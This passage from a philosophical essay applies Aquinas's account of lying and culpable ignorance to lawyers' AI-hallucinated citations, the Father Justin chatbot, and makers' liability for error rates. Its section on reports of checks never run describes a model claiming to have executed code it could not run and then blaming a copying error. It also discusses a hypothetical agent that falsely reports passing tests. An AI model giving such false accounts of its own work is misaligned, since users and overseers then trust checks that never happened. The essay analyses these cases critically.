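In a later question, also on Aquinas.cc, Aquinas says that what a person must know depends partly on his state or office, and that nobody is obliged to know the theorems of geometry. He adds that neglecting to learn lessens the fault of the sin that results, because the will consents to that sin only indirectly. Affected ignorance seems to increase the fault, because the person accepts being ignorant so that he can sin more freely.

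A lawyer has a duty to read the decisions he cites. Schwartz could have done so, because he knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. His ignorance was therefore negligent. He said he would never have submitted the cases if he had known they were fake. If that is true, his ignorance lessens his fault but doesn't remove it.

Castel notes that Schwartz may have searched for *Varghese* before 1 March and failed to find it, though Schwartz's testimony is unclear about the date. Schwartz explained that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. A lawyer who cites a case he couldn't find, without saying so, has not lied if he believes it exists, but he has presented something doubtful as certain. If Schwartz had written a note that February saying the case must be fake, the filing would be a lie.

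By signing the filing, LoDuca certified under the federal rules that its legal claims were justified to the best of his knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry. He knew he had made no inquiry. He may have been sincere about the cases, but if he understood what his signature certified, he knowingly made a false statement about himself. Castel cites an earlier ruling that makes the same point about a person who claims personal knowledge that he knows he doesn't have.

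### What the lawyers said once they had reason to doubt

On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. On 11 and 12 April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He signed a letter asking for more time on the grounds that he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one on vacation, and LoDuca admitted at the hearing that he had known what the letter said when he signed it. This is the clearest lie in the case, with all three falsities present, and it didn't involve ChatGPT. LoDuca explained that he had wanted to get Schwartz the time he needed, which would make this one of Aquinas's useful lies, but still a lie.

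The affidavit of 25 April, which Schwartz wrote for LoDuca to sign, is harder to judge. Attached to it were what it presented as copies or excerpts of the decisions, with a warning that they might be incomplete because they were "only what is made available by online database". Schwartz didn't mention ChatGPT or disclose that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. Castel found that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that two of the decisions did not exist and had consciously avoided confirming it.

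American courts may treat conscious avoidance as equivalent to knowledge, unless the person actually believed the opposite. This is close to affected ignorance, but it doesn't settle whether Schwartz lied, because a man who has avoided finding something out may have no belief about it. But if he thinks a document is probably fake and presents it as genuine, he is speaking against what he has in his mind. On this reasoning, the affidavit was formally false if the court read Schwartz correctly, although Aquinas does not discuss such a case. Proof that he still believed the decisions were real in late April would make the affidavit rash instead.

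A month later Schwartz swore that he had used ChatGPT "to supplement" his research. At the hearing he agreed that it had been his research, apart from a failed attempt on another service, where he had at least been able to confirm two of the cases. Unlike his claims about *Varghese*, this concerned what he himself had done, so he could hardly have been mistaken. He also gave two accounts of the exchange in which ChatGPT vouched for *Varghese*. In May he suggested that its answer had misled him into relying on the case, and in June he said that it had confirmed his suspicion that the program was unreliable. At least one account must be wrong, and since both describe what he himself thought, he probably gave one of them against his own mind, unless his memory had failed him.

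The court's reasoning draws roughly the same distinctions as Aquinas. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders. He found bad faith in their conscious avoidance and their false and misleading statements. He fined the two men and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

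### Later filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system invented, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. It had 1,455 on 17 May, so it grew by about five a day, though some additions may be older decisions. The list counts decisions, not filings or penalties, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

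American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. As these cases become more common, lawyers ought to know more about the risk. Schwartz could say in 2023 that he had never heard of a chatbot inventing cases. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Jerry Edwards of Louisiana wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". The lawyer before him had used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. He believed it was accurate, so he hadn't lied. But he had already seen the program make this mistake, so his ignorance was easier to cure than Schwartz's.

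A New York ruling from February 2026, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, had much heavier consequences. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a further brief cited another invented case. He blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms rather than intentional misconduct", according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* (2026).

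This might have had some force as a defence of the first brief, because a person who repeats a hallucination he believes is not lying. But each filing was a new statement, and he knew more each time. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that he knew, or had consciously avoided learning, that existing law did not support what he cited. She entered judgment against his client, and in October she made him pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

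### Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, offered a chatbot with an on-screen priest called Father Justin. Deseret News (2024) reported that when a user began with the words Catholics use to open a confession, the character stayed in role and "absolved" her at the end. Another user said it had claimed that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could perform weddings. On 24 April Catholic Answers renamed the character Justin.

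The absolution and the claim to be a priest need separate verdicts. Catholics believe that a priest who says "I absolve you" is absolving the penitent, not reporting that somebody else has already forgiven the sins. Like a marriage vow, the formula is what Searle calls a declaration. If a wedding guest stands up and pronounces the couple married, he hasn't misinformed anyone, but his words are void. Father Justin's absolution was void in the same way, whether or not machines can state things. Aquinas might not have separated doing from stating so sharply, since elsewhere in the *Summa* he asks whether the words that consecrate the bread at Mass are true.

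A reader commenting on an interview in The Pillar, a Catholic news site, asked whether the makers had broken canon 1379, a church law that penalises a person who attempts to give sacramental absolution but cannot do so validly. The canon forbids the attempt rather than any falsehood involved. It also doesn't seem to apply here, since the program isn't a person and the makers don't appear to have tried to absolve anyone.

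If the program can make statements, its claim to be ordained was a false one. It would be hard to show that the claim contradicted anything the program otherwise treated as true. A writer in The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, found that in ordinary conversation the chatbot said clearly that it could not forgive sins or confer sacraments, but that it still gave the standard formula to users who pressed it for absolution. Someone who opens a confession with a cartoon priest may be inviting it to play a scene. If she was testing the program, she knew it was a scene and nobody was misled. But if she meant her confession, the program's words misled her about something that mattered a great deal to her.

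The makers, unlike the program, certainly can lie. According to *Lying*, a person can lie with a nod, so he could also lie with a drawing of a clerical collar. But the makers seem to have intended the collar as a costume. *Just "Justin" for Now* (Check, 2024), a statement by Catholic Answers' president, says they chose a priest to convey "a quality of knowledge and authority" and out of respect for the clergy. The organisation's IT director told the public he was confident users would "not mistake the AI for a human being" (America, 2024). If he was sincere, the collar worked like the chef's hat on a recipe app. By Augustine's rule about figures of speech, it stated only what its audience ought to have understood by it.

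This defence has a weak point. Catholics trust a priest's answers partly because a bishop has vouched for him, and the character drew on some of that trust. If the makers had thought the app's answers unreliable but used the collar to make people believe them, they would have deceived users about the app, even if nobody mistook it for a human being. No published evidence suggests that they did this. Church Times' *Avatar priest 'unfrocked' after online blunders* (2024) reports that the makers had tested the app for six months, which suggests that they wanted the answers to be right.

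The makers may still have been negligent. Check wrote that they had not anticipated that someone might ask a computer graphic for absolution. A Catholic organisation could be expected to know what Catholics ask priests for, so this looks like ignorance of something its office required it to know. The chatbot also regularly denied having a priest's powers, which is odd if nobody had thought about the matter, though the underlying language model might have produced the denials without instructions. The collar would be a lie if the makers had written that they wanted users to think a priest was answering, or if they had instructed the program to claim ordination. The program's invention would then be their statement.

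### A report of a check that never took place

People increasingly give language models whole tasks, such as fixing a program and testing the fix, and read only the model's final report. That report can be false even when the work is good.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, documented false reports of this kind in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). OpenAI had let it test o3, a model that reasons before it answers, ahead of release. In these tests o3 had no tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run code, and in one conversation it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user challenged a non-prime number that o3 claimed to have tested for primality, it blamed a copying error.

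If machines state nothing, such a report is like a green dashboard light whose sensor has come loose. If they do make statements, the report is materially false. This is easier to establish than for most hallucinations, because a log of the system's own operations shows whether it ran anything, with no need for outside records such as a parish register.

With a person, we could go almost directly from there to a verdict of lying, since people usually know whether they have just done something. Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer, filed two briefs containing nonexistent cases, then told a federal court that she manually checks case names and citations against legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that any suggestion that she had done so here was "obviously false", because a manual check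 would have exposed the fakes at once. She had described only her "typical" process and had not sworn that she followed it in this case, so her statement might have been true. The judge objected to its implication that she had checked these citations, and she would have known whether she had. He fined her $2,500.

The same inference is weaker for o3. Transluce suggested that part of the trouble might be that such models lose their earlier reasoning between messages. When a user asks how o3 got its number, it may have no record to consult and may state a guess as fact. Transluce also suggested that training with tools and testing without them may have played a part. In that case, "I ran the code" would often have been true during training.

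These explanations don't fit every agent. Suppose a coding agent fixes a booking website and ends its report with "all 42 tests pass", but the list of commands in its context includes no test. As with the faulty heater, the truth is in the same context as the falsehood, which strengthens the case for formal falsity. Even so, the agent may have produced a standard closing line without using the list. If its reasoning was that the tests would take too long and that the user would accept the work if told they had passed, the line would be a lie in the functional sense. It would also be an attempt to deceive, since the plan would fail if the user didn't believe it. The reasoning, if it is a faithful record, could therefore change the milder verdict in either direction.

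ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was on Westlaw was an earlier case of the same fault, since only a search could have justified it. Such false reports are especially damaging because people accept them instead of checking for themselves, as the Louisiana lawyer accepted Claude's corrections. Consulting more machines does not reliably help. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) describes a litigant in Connecticut who used four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations. A user who was told that a check took place has a better excuse than one who received only an answer, at least until he learns how unreliable such reports are.

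### A right answer by luck

The model that gave Adam Kalai three wrong birthdays could have guessed the right one on a fourth try. If 10,000 people with equally obscure birthdays each asked for their own, and the model picked dates at random, about 27 would get the right answer, stated as confidently as the wrong ones.

Those 27 people read nothing false, whether or not the program's output counts as a statement. The answer didn't go against the program's mind, because the program had no view about the date. Nobody intended to deceive. A benchmark would score the answer as correct, and it is a hallucination only if the term includes unsupported output. It is still rash, because the program presented a guess as knowledge.

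A person who guesses sincerely is trying to say something true, so her answer, unlike the householder's, is not true "by accident" in Aquinas's sense. She was lucky only in being right on weak grounds.

*Mata* contains a human example. Castel notes that most of the real authorities in the brief did not support the points the lawyers cited them for, but he makes an exception for *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, a Supreme Court decision. LoDuca hadn't read *Iqbal* either, so he was as careless in vouching for it as for *Varghese*, though nobody would have complained if all the citations had been as sound.

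Asking the question again could overturn the verdict on the birthday. If the program gives the same correct date in twenty fresh conversations, it wasn't guessing, and there was nothing wrong with the answer. The verdict would also change if the user had asked for a guess, since the program would then not have been claiming to know.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the first question only to the machine, since the lawyers and the makers of Father Justin can clearly state things. The middle columns therefore differ only in some of the rows about machines. "Lie" in the third column means a lie in the functional sense, which a Thomist would say no machine can tell.

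| What was said | If machines state nothing | If machines can state things | What would overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's invented decisions | A false likeness of case law | Materially false and rash, not a lie | A record that it had recognised them as invented |
| The lawyers' filing of 1 March | Materially false and rash, not a lie about the cases | The same | Proof that Schwartz already thought *Varghese* was fake |
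| LoDuca's letter about his vacation | A lie | The same | Nothing likely, since he admitted it |
| The affidavit of 25 April | Probably a lie by Schwartz | The same | Proof that he still believed in the decisions |
| Father Justin's absolution | Void, not false | The same | A priest speaking through the character |
| Father Justin's claim to be ordained | A false sentence that nobody stated | Materially false, probably not a lie | Instructions from the makers to claim it |
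| The collar on the character | A costume, perhaps a careless one | The same | Evidence that the makers wanted users to believe in a real priest |
| An agent's report of a test it never ran | A false reading | Materially false, possibly a lie | Reasoning that shows whether it knew |
| A birthday guessed correctly | A true sentence that nobody stated | True but rash | The same correct date every time |

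### People who repeat an output and people who build the system

Schwartz told a court that a particular decision existed. The company that made the chatbot told nobody that, and it could not have known which decisions its program would invent for him. But a company may know how often its program is wrong, which a user doesn't know.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions of a tool with a 17% rate has an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer. At 33%, the chance is about 98%. A company with these figures can be practically certain that its product will tell some customer something false today.

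The company doesn't will the false answers, even though it is certain some will occur. It would prefer every answer to be right, and its business would do better if they all were. It foresees the false answers without intending them, as the doctor does with the drowsiness caused by a drug he prescribes. By Aquinas's definition, then, selling the tool isn't lying. But in I-II, question 20, article 5, he says that if someone sees that many evils may follow from what he does, and does it anyway, his will is more disordered as a result.

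Because the company foresees errors, it also can't use the careful archer's excuse. He didn't know that anyone was on the road, whereas the company knows roughly how often its program gives false answers. Its fault therefore depends on the care it takes. It could mark the answers that the program has weak grounds for, link each case to its full text, and tell customers the error rate. If it has done all this, a lawyer who files an unread citation has little to complain about. He can't plead the brand's reputation either. In April 2026, after a lawyer had admitted using a Westlaw research tool, a federal appeals court observed that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers, according to Vaquill AI. If the company has kept the error rate to itself, the lawyer's ignorance is more excusable and the company is more at fault.

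A company can also lie directly about its product. If it knows that a fifth of the answers contain hallucinations and advertises the tool as free of them, it is lying, because it says something false against its own mind. This is so whether or not a machine can lie. A company that has never measured the rate could make the same claim without lying, if it believed the claim. But if it avoided measuring so that it could keep making the claim, that would be affected ignorance.
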